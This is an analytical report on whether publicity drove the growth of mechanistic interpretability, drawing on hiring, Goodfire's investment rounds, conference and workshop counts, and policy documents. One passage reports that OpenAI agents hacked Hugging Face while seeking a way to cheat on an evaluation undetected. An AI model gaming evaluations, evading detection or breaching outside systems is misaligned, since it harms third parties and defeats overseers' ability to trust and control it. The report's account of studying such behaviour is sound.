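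### When more applicants do not mean more researchers

Nanda, who has mentored about 50 people, said that people often consider only the fields that others talk about, which gives some support to the idea that attention matters. He expected mechanistic interpretability to attract too many applicants compared with other kinds of safety research, and advised people with no strong preference to choose a more neglected area.

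But he also gave other reasons for the field's popularity. Its problems appeal to people who enjoy puzzles, it has better teaching materials than newer areas, and beginners can start with free computing resources and see results quickly. These attractions don't depend on press coverage, though coverage could help people discover them.

Nanda also confirmed that the time available for hiring and mentoring limits the field's growth, however many people apply. 80,000 Hours reported that about seven of the people he had mentored were doing important work at leading AI companies, and several others were in government or regulatory roles. People who train in interpretability may end up in another field. One of Nanda's former trainees, for example, went to work full time on AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted.

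Publicity may instead have given employers better candidates to choose from. If an employer has ten posts to fill and the number of good applicants doubles, the headcount still rises by ten, but the new team may be stronger. Publicity could also have helped companies fill specialised posts sooner. Neither effect would appear in an annual count of staff.

Headcounts are more useful for ruling out claims that publicity had a large effect. They show that most of Anthropic's 2023 hiring came too early for the October paper's publicity to explain it, and they don't show the team later growing faster than the company. A smaller effect is still possible and would be easier to see in monthly application figures.

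## Evidence from investment

Goodfire, a San Francisco startup, accounts for about half of the staff McAleese counted at interpretability organisations founded in 2024. It sells tools for looking inside AI models and changing how they behave. It raised $207 million in three rounds between August 2024 and February 2026, and some investors in each round publicly explained why they invested.

### What Goodfire sells

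Goodfire's first product, Ember, let customers do roughly what Anthropic had done with the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Contrary Research, Goodfire launched it in December 2024 with two of Meta's open Llama models. Customers could search features found with sparse autoencoders, strengthen or weaken them, and use the altered model over the internet. SiliconANGLE's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raises $50M in funding* (2025) gives the example of an engineer who asks for a model that puts puns in all its answers. Ember then finds and changes the relevant parts of the model. Customers could also use features as detectors, for example to give the model more detailed instructions for writing code when a feature for programming requests became active.

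Goodfire charged $0.35 per million tokens for the smaller model and $1.90 for the larger one, and limited each organisation to 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer who used the larger model continuously at that limit for a year would have paid about $50,000. Goodfire would have needed a thousand such customers to earn in a year what it raised in April 2025. Some partners may have paid on other terms, but investors were probably betting more on future demand than on existing sales.

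By 2026 Goodfire was working more closely with a few partners. It announced its third funding round in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which offered these partners a "model design environment" for shaping models during training, monitoring them in use and extracting scientific knowledge from them. Goodfire reported that it had used interpretability in training to halve a language model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). It had also studied a biological model built by another company, Prima Mente, and found a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease.

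### The founders and the 2024 seed round

Goodfire's founders were working towards starting a company before Golden Gate Claude was released. Contrary Research reports that Eric Ho and Dan Balsam left RippleMatch, a recruitment startup, in 2023 because they thought reducing the risks of AI was the most important problem to work on. That December, Ho argued on LessWrong that for-profit companies could grow much faster than non-profits and bring new sources of money into AI safety. Tom McGrath, who had co-founded DeepMind's interpretability team, left Google in March 2024 and set out to make the field useful by starting a company.

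The three founded Goodfire in June 2024, within weeks of the demonstration, but all of them had left their jobs by then. The October 2023 paper came early enough that it could have influenced Ho and Balsam's choice of interpretability, but it can't explain McGrath's interest, since he had already worked on the subject for years.

Golden Gate Claude could have influenced Goodfire's seed round (a startup's first substantial outside funding). Goodfire announced the $7 million round on 15 August 2024, twelve weeks after the demonstration opened. Lightspeed, the venture capital firm that led the round, argued in *Goodfire* (2024) that training a model is an expensive and imprecise way to change its behaviour, and that writing better prompts soon stops helping. It saw an alternative in "recent research results from major AI labs", which suggested that engineers could "map" the brains of language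 models and make "surgical modifications".

This is the closest any of Goodfire's main investors came to citing one of the publicity episodes. Anthropic had titled its May summary *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* and had described the change made in the bridge demonstration as "surgical". But "mapping" and "surgical" are common words in the field, and Lightspeed named no lab or paper. It used the research to argue that the product was possible, and gave other reasons to expect customers, such as the difficulty of debugging language models and new rules that would require companies to explain their AI. Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, also emphasised customers' problems, citing a McKinsey survey in which 44% of business leaders reported at least one negative consequence of unintended model behaviour.

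Wu and colleagues' comparison with prompting later showed that the promise of surgical editing went beyond the evidence. In a 2025 interview, published as Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Ho acknowledged that Goodfire "haven't quite cracked" precise edits without unintended side effects. If Golden Gate Claude helped to attract investors, it may have done so partly by making steering look more precise than it was.

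### The April 2025 round and Anthropic's part in it

Menlo Ventures led Goodfire's second funding round, which raised $50 million and valued the company at $200 million, according to Contrary Research. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors. In Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025), Deedy Das, a partner at the firm, describes this as Anthropic's first direct investment in another company.

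Menlo published its announcement on 17 April, a week before Amodei's essay, so the essay cannot have caused the round. The publicity for the circuit papers probably did not cause it either, because three weeks is a short time to arrange a deal of this size. Anthropic also knew its own results before it published them. Its connection with Goodfire began even earlier, when Menlo backed Goodfire's seed round through the Anthology Fund, which Menlo and Anthropic run together.

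The investment and the essay probably came from the same strategy. In a statement for Goodfire's announcement, Amodei said that people's ability to understand AI systems "must keep pace" with what the systems can do, and called mechanistic interpretability one of the best bets for achieving this. He developed this argument in the essay, where he mentioned that Anthropic was investing in interpretability startups. Anthropic also stood to gain financially if the essay made more companies want Goodfire's tools, so the investment may have led to the publicity.

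The other investors said they had invested mainly because of the people involved and the market they expected. Das wrote that AI models would soon be everywhere and that people would not accept being governed by black boxes. He added that he would not want to fly in a plane whose autopilot nobody understood. He also called Goodfire's team the best for the problem. By then it included Lee Sharkey, who had led early work on sparse autoencoders for language models at Apollo Research, and Nick Cammarata.

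Chesley (2025), in *Announcing Our Investment in Goodfire*, gave a more personal reason. His firm, Work-Bench, had known Ho for more than seven years and had invested in RippleMatch. He added that business customers and researchers kept telling the firm they couldn't see how their models worked.

Ho's interview with Sequoia, recorded after the essay came out, is better evidence that Anthropic's research mattered to Goodfire. He credited Sharkey's group with pioneering sparse autoencoders for language models and Anthropic with popularising them, and called the results of the two monosemanticity papers "a really big moment for interpretability". When the interviewer asked about Anthropic's investment, Ho brought up Amodei's essay to explain what the two companies had in common. The essay had therefore become part of how Goodfire presented itself, and could have helped it raise money later.

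### The 2026 round

Goodfire announced its $150 million round on 5 February 2026, nine months after the essay. The round valued the company at $1.25 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. The essay came early enough to have influenced the deal, but the lead investor, B Capital, had already invested in Goodfire in April 2025, before Amodei published.

B Capital also gave a reason unrelated to Anthropic. In a press release carried in Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation to Design Models* (2026), its partner Yan-David Erlich said that at Weights & Biases, which sells software for tracking machine learning experiments, he had watched thousands of teams monitor their models without being able to understand why the models behaved as they did. Work-Bench also invested again. In *Goodfire raises $150M Series B to advance the frontier of AI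 interpretability*, it attributed this to "community & long-term conviction".

| Investor | Round | Main reason given | Cites Anthropic's research | Cites customers' needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightspeed | 2024 | Engineers need a better way to edit models | Perhaps, among results from "major AI labs" | Yes |
| Menlo Ventures | 2025 | People will not accept black boxes, and the team is strong | No | Yes |
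| Anthropic | 2025 | Understanding must keep pace with capabilities | No | No |
| Work-Bench | 2025 | Long acquaintance with the founder | No | Yes |
| B Capital | 2026 | Teams can't tell why their models behave as they do | No | Yes |

None of these investors mentioned Golden Gate Claude. B Capital was the only one in the table that could have cited the essay, and it did not. Goodfire also had more to show in 2026 than a year earlier, including the Alzheimer's result and partnerships with Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic. In its press release, the company placed itself in a growing group of "neolabs", young companies that pursue research the largest AI developers have neglected. If investors were keen on such companies in general, some of the increase in Goodfire's valuation had little to do with interpretability.

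### OpenAI's interest

In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had spoken with the startup several times that summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to work out how the company's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside OpenAI.

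In the best-known breach, in July, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation without being caught, according to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). By September, OpenAI was rethinking a range of safety strategies in response to fears among its employees and others, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*.

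These incidents explain OpenAI's interest much better than the publicity does. The breaches had just given OpenAI an urgent reason to find out why its models had misbehaved, whereas Golden Gate Claude was by then two years old and the essay was more than a year old. The incidents explain less well why OpenAI turned to Goodfire in particular. Altman's interest in Cammarata's work may be part of the reason, but Cammarata's widely discussed post of October 2026 came too late to have started the talks.

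Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could do more good, or at least be more valuable, in some other arrangement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The two companies nevertheless agreed on 16 November to work together. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI, names Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four outside organisations that will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards. Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI, where they will use its platform to monitor training runs, find faults and improve alignment.

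Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's findings will mainly be read by OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of them. Apollo Research, by contrast, will publish two reports with its conclusions and can say how any redactions affect those conclusions.

OpenAI also had political and competitive reasons for the programme. It presented the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September 2026. Altman had separately promised to bring in independent evaluators after Anthropic made a similar pledge. The programme is good evidence that OpenAI now finds interpretability useful, but OpenAI would have had these reasons to invite outside evaluators even if few people had heard of the field.

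### Other companies and grants

Tilde is the most useful comparison with Goodfire. It also began in 2024, built its tools on sparse autoencoders and raised a similar amount at first, $8 million from Khosla Ventures. It released its own tool for controlling models a week before Goodfire's Ember. Yet Contrary Research still listed its funding as $8 million in August 2025, when Goodfire had raised $57 million. Wisent, a startup founded in 2025 that alters models' activations to change their behaviour, had raised between £250,000 and £500,000.

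All three companies could benefit from the field's higher profile, so publicity alone can't explain why Goodfire raised so much more. Its well-known researchers and ties to Anthropic are more likely reasons. The small sums raised by the other two companies also suggest that investors were not eager to fund every interpretability startup, though Wisent was younger and had little time to raise money.

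Grants could be a better test, because grant-makers don't need to persuade customers that a product will sell. But no grant-maker seems to have publicly named one of the episodes as its reason for funding interpretability, so it remains unclear whether the publicity led to funding.

### What deals can show about publicity

Investors write their announcements partly to attract other founders and to help the companies they have just invested in. A firm that first noticed interpretability through Golden Gate Claude would probably prefer to write about its long-held convictions. The lack of any mention of Golden Gate Claude in the announcements therefore doesn't rule out an influence, particularly on the seed round.

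Deals are better evidence of what buyers value than of how they found it. They also depend on very few people. Anthropic, the source of the publicity, was involved in two of Goodfire's three rounds. A stronger test would use investors' private records to see when each firm first looked at an interpretability startup and who suggested it. Records from firms that decided not to invest would be just as informative, because publicity may have got Goodfire many meetings that never led to a deal.

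## Evidence from papers and workshops

Conference papers give a broader picture of academic interest than Goodfire's funding does, because thousands of researchers choose what to study and where to submit their work, while the funding depended on a few investors. Submission deadlines also show whether researchers finished a paper before or after an episode of publicity.

### Safety papers at three conferences

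In 2026 researchers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading general conferences on machine learning. The model used each paper's title and abstract to place it in one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It classed 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety and assigned each of them one of 17 subjects.

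| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share | Safety papers if the share had not changed since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 64 |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 136 |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 509 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | 728 |

The last column adjusts for the growth of the conferences. In 2024, for example, that growth alone would have raised the number of safety papers from 101 to 136, but it doesn't explain the other 234.

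Interpretability is the largest subject, with 657 papers over the eight years. Alignment training, which teaches models to behave as intended, is second with 457, and adversarial robustness, which studies how well models resist inputs designed to fool them, is third with 298.

The researchers acknowledge that the boundary of the safety class is blurred. An interpretability paper whose abstract doesn't mention safety could be classified as explainable AI and left out of the count. If publicity persuaded authors to present the same work as safety research, the count would rise without any new research. The count also depends heavily on how safety is defined. Boris the Brave (2025), in *My Trip to NeurIPS 2025*, estimated that about half a dozen posters in the main programme, or 0.1%, were specifically about safety. At the classifier's rate for that year, NeurIPS would have had more than 300.

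The count also leaves out workshop papers, preprints and company reports. Anthropic published the papers behind the publicity episodes on its own website, so these figures mostly omit the research that made the field famous. They measure how far mainstream machine learning took up the subject.

### What the submission deadlines rule out

Authors submit papers several months before a conference. They can revise an accepted paper, but they chose its subject long before it was accepted.

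| Conference | Submissions closed | Position among the episodes |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | End of September 2023 | A week before the October 2023 paper |
| ICML 2024 | Start of February 2024 | Four months after the October 2023 paper |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 22 May 2024 | The day before Golden Gate Claude |
| ICLR 2025 | Start of October 2024 | Four months after Golden Gate Claude |
| ICML 2025 | End of January 2025 | Eight months after Golden Gate Claude |
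| NeurIPS 2025 | Mid-May 2025 | Three weeks after Amodei's essay |

Golden Gate Claude can't explain why the safety share nearly tripled in 2024, because authors had submitted all of that year's papers before the demonstration opened. None of the episodes can explain how interpretability became the largest safety subject either. It overtook adversarial robustness in 2023, and authors submitted that year's papers between September 2022 and May 2023.

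The October 2023 paper could have influenced some of the 2024 papers, but not those at ICLR, because the ICLR deadline had already passed. If it had been a major cause of the jump, ICML and NeurIPS should have had clearly higher safety shares than ICLR that year. The researchers describe the three shares as similar, which is weak evidence against a large effect. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 fits the timing better, since it came ten months before the ICLR deadline.

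Golden Gate Claude could have influenced papers at all three conferences in 2025, though a student who saw it in May 2024 had only four months to finish something for ICLR. The circuit papers and Amodei's essay came too late for most of the work at NeurIPS 2025, so any effect should appear in 2026. The safety share did not grow faster after Golden Gate Claude. It rose by 2.6 percentage points in 2024, 1.9 in 2025 and 2.3 in 2026. These figures cover all safety research, so they don't rule out a change within interpretability.

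Most of the growth came from outside the organisations that specialise in AI safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a verified link to a safety organisation or funder the researchers tracked. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, although the researchers think they missed about a tenth of such links. Publicity would have to reach people outside those organisations, but those people are also the most likely to have followed the general move to language models.

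### Interpretability and other fast-growing topics

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) provides a separate count that can be used to follow mechanistic interpretability year by year. It uses topic labels extracted from the titles and keywords of 80,814 papers from the same three conferences, plus ACL (language) and CVPR (computer vision).

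| Topic | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | None | 47 | 216 | 4.6 times |
| Retrieval-augmented generation (letting a model look things up) | 1 | 22 | 97 | 4.4 times |
| Flow matching (a way to train image generators) | 1 | 30 | 118 | 3.9 times |
| State space models (an alternative to transformers) | 3 | 11 | 42 | 3.8 times |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 13 | 27 | 100 | 3.7 times |
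| All accepted papers | 12,121 | 14,399 | 19,800 | 1.4 times |

The timing of the growth in mechanistic interpretability papers is consistent with an effect of publicity. The number of papers doubled to 27 in 2024 and then rose to 100 in 2025, the first year in which Golden Gate Claude could have had much influence. If the topic had grown only as fast as the conferences, there would have been 37 papers in 2025, so conference growth does not explain the other 63.

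The comparison with other topics gives much less support to publicity as an explanation. Flow matching and state space models both grew slightly faster than mechanistic interpretability, though few people outside machine learning have heard of either, so a technical topic can grow this quickly without a famous demonstration. Khanbayov and Kurban selected these topics because they were growing fast, however, so the table doesn't show that a rise of 3.7 times is normal.

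Between 2023 and 2025, mechanistic interpretability grew about twice as much as research on language models, but hardly more than safety research in general, which is a closer comparison. Papers labelled mechanistic interpretability increased 7.7 times, papers with a language-model keyword increased 3.9 times, and the classifier's count of all safety papers increased 7.4 times. The interpretability and safety figures come from different methods and overlapping sets of papers, so they are only roughly comparable. Comparing them also would not show whether publicity drew researchers into other safety work.

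Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that the growth came from the spread of language models, because people have more reason to understand a model as its decisions become more important. They expect 300 to 500 mechanistic interpretability papers a year by 2027. This forecast is rough, because their method for spotting topics about to grow quickly was right only 27% of the time in tests on past data.

Some of the increase may also come from researchers relabeling their work. They use "mechanistic interpretability" for a strict kind of causal explanation, for any study of a model's internals, or for the community around AI safety that made the term popular. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that scattered research communities increasingly came together under the term as interest grew. Someone who had studied the internals of language models for years could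 adopt the label in 2025 and add a paper to the count without changing subject. Publicity may have made the label more attractive, but that is a smaller effect than attracting new researchers.

The number of preprints was already rising by 2021. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that arXiv papers on mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders and probing (testing what information a model's activations contain) doubled from about 34 in 2020 to 69 in 2021, then reached 657 in 2025. (The conference classification's eight-year total is also 657, by coincidence.) From 2021 to 2025, papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method used to train chatbots on people's preferences, went from 25 to 1,777. Their number grew far faster because the method became a standard part of building commercial models, which suggests that practical use can matter more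 than press coverage.

### Submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop

Workshops are one-day or two-day meetings attached to a conference. They accept shorter and less finished work than the main programme, so they should reflect new interest sooner. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop has taken place three times, and its submissions more than doubled from each one to the next.

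| Edition | Deadline | Submissions | Average growth per month since the previous edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2024 | 29 May 2024 | 143 | |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 22 August 2025 | 320 | 5.6% |
| ICML 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 801 | 11.4% |

The deadlines come from the organisers' calls for papers. Almost 15 months passed between the first two, so the workshop grew by (320/143)^(1/14.8) − 1, or 5.6%, a month. That is faster than the three main conferences, where the number of accepted papers grew by about 2.7% a month between 2024 and 2025. It is also faster than computer science on arXiv, where *KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026) estimates that the number of papers grew by 25.2% a year from 2023 to 2025, or 1.9% a month.

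The first edition is a useful baseline because its deadline, announced in *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, fell six days after Golden Gate Claude opened. Hardly anyone could have started and finished a paper in that time. The growth to 320 submissions therefore came in the period when the demonstration, the circuit papers and the essay could all have had an effect. If submissions had grown at the main conferences' pace, they would have reached only about 212.

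But the workshop grew twice as fast after August 2025, when there were no further publicity episodes. A delayed effect could explain some of this growth, since a student inspired by Amodei's essay might need a year to produce a paper. The timing better fits the spread of AI coding and writing tools, though.

The workshop's programme chairs measured several signs of this change. Single-author papers rose from 9% of submissions in 2024 (about 13 papers) to 24% in 2026 (about 192). This rise accounts for just over a quarter of the total increase in submissions. Without single-author papers, submissions would have grown by a factor of 4.7 over the two years instead of 5.6. The share of papers whose first author had submitted more than one paper rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author on six.

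The chairs also ran every submission through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. They found more AI writing in 2026, especially in papers by single authors and by people who submitted several. Pangram's results depend only on style, so they don't show whether an AI model did the research or merely polished a researcher's English. Clearer cases were the 59 of 801 submissions that the chairs rejected before review for incomprehensible abstracts or made-up references.

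Most of the best work still appeared to come from people. More than 90% of the workshop's spotlight papers had less than a quarter of their text flagged. Reviewers were also using AI, which made weak papers harder to filter out. For 24 largely AI-written papers that had both AI-written and human reviews, scores in the AI-written reviews averaged 1.38 points higher. The chairs did not try to work out how much of the growth came from AI tools and how much from the field's expansion.

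In its 2026 call for papers, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop welcomed papers already accepted at ICML or under review at NeurIPS, so authors could submit work they had written for other venues. The number of submissions is therefore a poor guide to the number of new researchers. Attendance may be a better guide, because people have to spend a day there. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that more than 600 people attended the 2025 workshop.

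### The rejected workshop proposal

The workshop did not take place at ICML 2025. In a footnote to his essay that April, Amodei wrote that he was concerned by reports that ICML had rejected a very popular mechanistic interpretability workshop "on seemingly pretextual grounds". He saw this as a sign of "substantial cultural resistance in academia". If the reports were true, he added, the decision was short-sighted at a time when AI academics were looking for ways to stay relevant.

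Amodei was repeating what he had heard, and he did not say who made the decision or why. The workshop's organisers and ICML do not seem to have published an account of it, so outsiders cannot judge whether the reasons were a pretext. The available information about workshop selection gives some reason for caution.

*Workshops at ICLR 2025*, by Sui, Alquier and colleagues, reports that the conference accepted 40 of 122 workshop proposals that year and 20 of 103 the year before. If ICML had similar rates, even a good proposal could easily have failed. When ICML (2026) announced its workshops for the following year, it explained that two chairs had made all the decisions without outside reviewers, and that strict limits on space had forced hard choices. Such a process can reject a popular workshop without any hostility towards its subject, but it offers little protection if the chairs dislike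 the subject.

ICML 2025 hosted a workshop called Actionable Interpretability, so a general refusal to discuss the subject seems unlikely. The chairs may have thought two interpretability workshops were too many, or preferred the one that promised practical results. In either case, Amodei could still be right to suspect that they were less welcoming to the community associated with AI safety.

The setback was short. In July, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) invited papers for another edition at NeurIPS that December, and ICML accepted the workshop again for 2026. Amodei's complaint may have brought the organisers some sympathy, but there is no sign that it influenced either conference. ICML reportedly rejected the workshop less than a year after Golden Gate Claude, so fame had not guaranteed the field a place on the academic programme.

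Some resistance may come from a shortage of qualified reviewers. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) explains that the conference now covers so many subjects that existing reviewers may not be qualified to judge the newest ones. Even experienced reviewers can struggle where the expert community is still forming. Authors in a new field could easily see this as prejudice.

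### Academics who were already studying interpretability

University researchers had been studying the inside of language models long before Anthropic's work became famous. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) counted papers in the interpretability and analysis category at the two main conferences on language processing. The number rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any category that had existed throughout that period. Authors submitted all of these papers before October 2023. The category is broad and includes studies that only test a model's behaviour, but its growth shows that academic interest was rising quickly before the publicity.

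In a citation network of 185,384 papers, Mosbach and colleagues found that most citations of interpretability work came from outside the field. They also surveyed 138 people who work on language processing, most of whom did not specialise in interpretability. All but five thought interpretability was important, and 60% of the non-specialists said it had given them research ideas. People who knew the work best were more critical of its contribution to progress, and a common complaint was that it rarely led to better models. The survey ran from March to June 2024, so only its last two weeks came after the release of Golden Gate Claude.

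*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that when the newer community approached academia, some academic researchers objected that it was "rediscovering" methods they had already developed. Supporters of the mechanistic approach replied that their detailed explanations gave a deeper understanding of how models behave. According to the review, this eventually became a productive exchange in which both sides reconsidered their methods.

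The complaint about credit has a good basis. Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders to decades of research on sparse coding, including a 1996 study by Olshausen and Field, and compare today's circuits with work from the early 1990s that extracted finite-state machines from neural networks. Someone who learned about the field from the Golden Gate Claude demo would know none of this. Amodei acknowledged in his essay that sparse autoencoders came from signal processing and that others had found the same use for them in parallel, but popular accounts seldom included such details.

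The division was never complete. The organisers of the 2024 workshop included Fazl Barez and Mor Geva, a co-author of *From Insights to Actions*. Both later worked on *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by researchers from universities, AI companies and independent institutes. The survey treats the older work as part of the field's history and supports calls for reproducible and falsifiable claims. Its chart of methods marks which studies are formally published, a distinction that matters because company websites and forum posts have been so influential in the field.

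Researchers in other subjects have also become interested. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that philosophers should help clarify the field's concepts as it "grows in influence". *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls mechanistic interpretability a "unique opportunity for cooperation" because it gives theorists many observations to explain. The paper also notes that the field has no agreed definition of a mechanistic description. Both invitations show respect for the research, but neither paper gives the publicity as a reason to collaborate.

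### Credit and resentment

Most academic accounts attribute the field's growth to the importance of language models and the available methods. They hardly mention publicity, though researchers rarely write in a paper that a newspaper article or a chatbot caught their attention.

Some researchers still doubted that the field was useful after it became well known. *Is Interpretability for Control or for Science*, an attendee's account of the Actionable Interpretability workshop, describes a panel that was asked how to interest other researchers who often consider interpretability not very useful. One panellist joked that there was no need to convince anyone to join. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* responds to the sceptics by arguing that neural networks should be a good deal easier to understand than living things, because people designed and built them, and that biologists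 have not given up on understanding living things.

An adviser to AxBench, a comparison in which prompting beat sparse autoencoders at steering, gave the clearest academic account of Golden Gate Claude's influence. The adviser wrote in 2026 that the demonstration had led the entire field to commit to sparse autoencoders, and that from then until the circuit papers appeared, people treated the method and the field as the same thing. Junior researchers sometimes thought there was no other way to study a model's internals.

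This recollection is stronger evidence than most because the adviser had publicly warned in August 2024, less than three months after the demonstration, that researchers were converging on autoencoders too soon. But the adviser works on rival methods and so has an obvious interest in the argument. Researchers may also have been reacting to the paper rather than the demonstration. "The entire field" is surely an exaggeration, because many academics continued with older methods.

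The complaint is mainly about who receives the attention. The adviser thinks Anthropic's ideas get a hearing because of the company's influence, while academics usually have to do well on a benchmark first. Anthropic had not compared its steering with simple prompting before the demonstration made the method famous, and it left that comparison to academics.

If the adviser is right, publicity changed which methods researchers chose more clearly than it changed how many people entered the field. A count of all interpretability papers would not show this shift, because a student who switched from another method to autoencoders would be counted either way. The concentration on one method also made the field more vulnerable. After Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had given up ambitious reverse engineering, the adviser noticed that many acquaintances became more sceptical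 of interpretability as a whole, including approaches that had never depended on autoencoders.

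## Evidence from policy documents and public claims

Politicians mostly had to rely on what other people told them about interpretability, whereas academics who doubted its value could read the papers. In late 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz began telling politicians in two countries that recent advances had solved the black box problem. Nobody had solved it, and critics later asked whether the publicity for interpretability had given the firm the idea.

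### The claim that the black box was solved

Andreessen Horowitz was arguing against restrictions on open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order with a plan for government guidelines on testing and approving AI models, and on 3 November the firm published a letter to him. The Press Herald reported that the signatories included the heads of three technology companies, Amjad Masad of Replit, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Tobi Lütke of Shopify. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also lists the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research.

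In the letter, the firm acknowledged that supporters of safety rules often describe AI models as black boxes, but wrote that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It used the same sentence in evidence to a House of Lords committee, and Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, used almost the same wording at a US Senate forum.

| Document | Date | Audience | Word used for the black box problem |
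|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | 3 November 2023 | President Biden | "resolved" |
| Casado's statement | 6 December 2023 | US Senate forum on AI risk | "solved" |
| Written evidence | Public by 8 January 2024 | House of Lords committee | "resolved" |

The three documents repeat a single claim. Long passages of Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models* match Casado's statement almost word for word, with Britain or the West in place of the United States. In one place the firm did not make the change and told the Lords that "America's AI leadership is crucial".

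*Written Statement of Martin Casado* (Casado, 2023) shows most clearly why the firm needed the claim. Casado compares open source to peer review, arguing that open software is safer than secret software because thousands or even millions of people can read each line and find its flaws. This works for ordinary programs because the lines contain the instructions. But an open AI model is released mainly as a list of billions of parameters, and reading them does not tell anyone how the model will behave. The black box problem is therefore a serious objection to Casado's argument, and he answered it by saying that the industry had solved the problem.

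Casado named no paper, company or method to support his claim, and nothing published by then came close to justifying it. Anthropic's October paper covered only a very small model.

The claim attracted little attention at first. The Press Herald covered the letter as part of a dispute over whether regulation would protect the largest companies from competition. In *Open Source AI*, McNamara (2023), an engineer who said he had signed the letter, praised open models for their transparency and security but did not mention the black box.

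### How researchers and signatories responded

Criticism grew once the evidence to the Lords became public. In January 2024 the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #46*, listed the item under the line "It seems you can just lie to the House of Lords". Scott Alexander, who had explained Anthropic's October paper on his blog, wrote in February that no AI researcher would support the claim, "despite some recent promising first steps". Scene Wiki's *A16Z* reproduces the passage, in which he concluded that the firm either did not understand the basics of a field it invested in or was lying.

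Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Leo Gao, who did early work on sparse autoencoders at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was quite accurate to say people don't understand how neural networks work.

By June 2024 both Casado and Carmack had admitted that the claim was wrong. Casado did so when pressed. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the statement before signing it, and called it "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, neither the firm nor any signatory has contacted either government to correct the record.

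*If Anyone Builds It* is a partisan source, since its authors think advanced AI could kill everyone and Casado's firm campaigns against the kind of regulation they want. But the main facts are not in doubt, because Casado's statement is in the Senate's files and the admissions came from people who had supported the claim.

### What the two legislatures wrote afterwards

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee does not seem to have believed Andreessen Horowitz. Its report *Large language models and generative AI*, published on 2 February 2024, cites the firm's evidence on other subjects, such as the risk of losing commercial advantage to countries with different values. But the report still describes the way a model reaches an answer as a "black box", because it is not always possible to trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. It adds only that "efforts are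 underway" to improve this.

The committee was well placed to spot the error in the investor's one-sentence claim. It had heard 41 expert witnesses and received more than 900 pages of written evidence, and Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, was advising it.

US senators reached a similar position. The Senate's roadmap for AI policy, published in May 2024, followed nine forums, including the one for which Casado had written. In a passage quoted in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, the senators note that some AI systems "have been referred to as 'black boxes'" and ask whether companies that use them are obeying existing laws. They would have had little reason to ask this if they had accepted that the problem was solved.

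The false claim therefore reached three sets of policymakers, and at least two of them continued to treat models as opaque. It may have influenced individual politicians or their staff, but the policymakers' published conclusions show no sign of it.

### Casper's ten predictions

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, accused Anthropic of safety washing and connected the accusation with the company's publicity. On 5 May 2024 he made ten predictions, each with a probability, about what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would do. The paper, on Claude 3 Sonnet, came out on 21 May, and he published the results of his predictions the same day.

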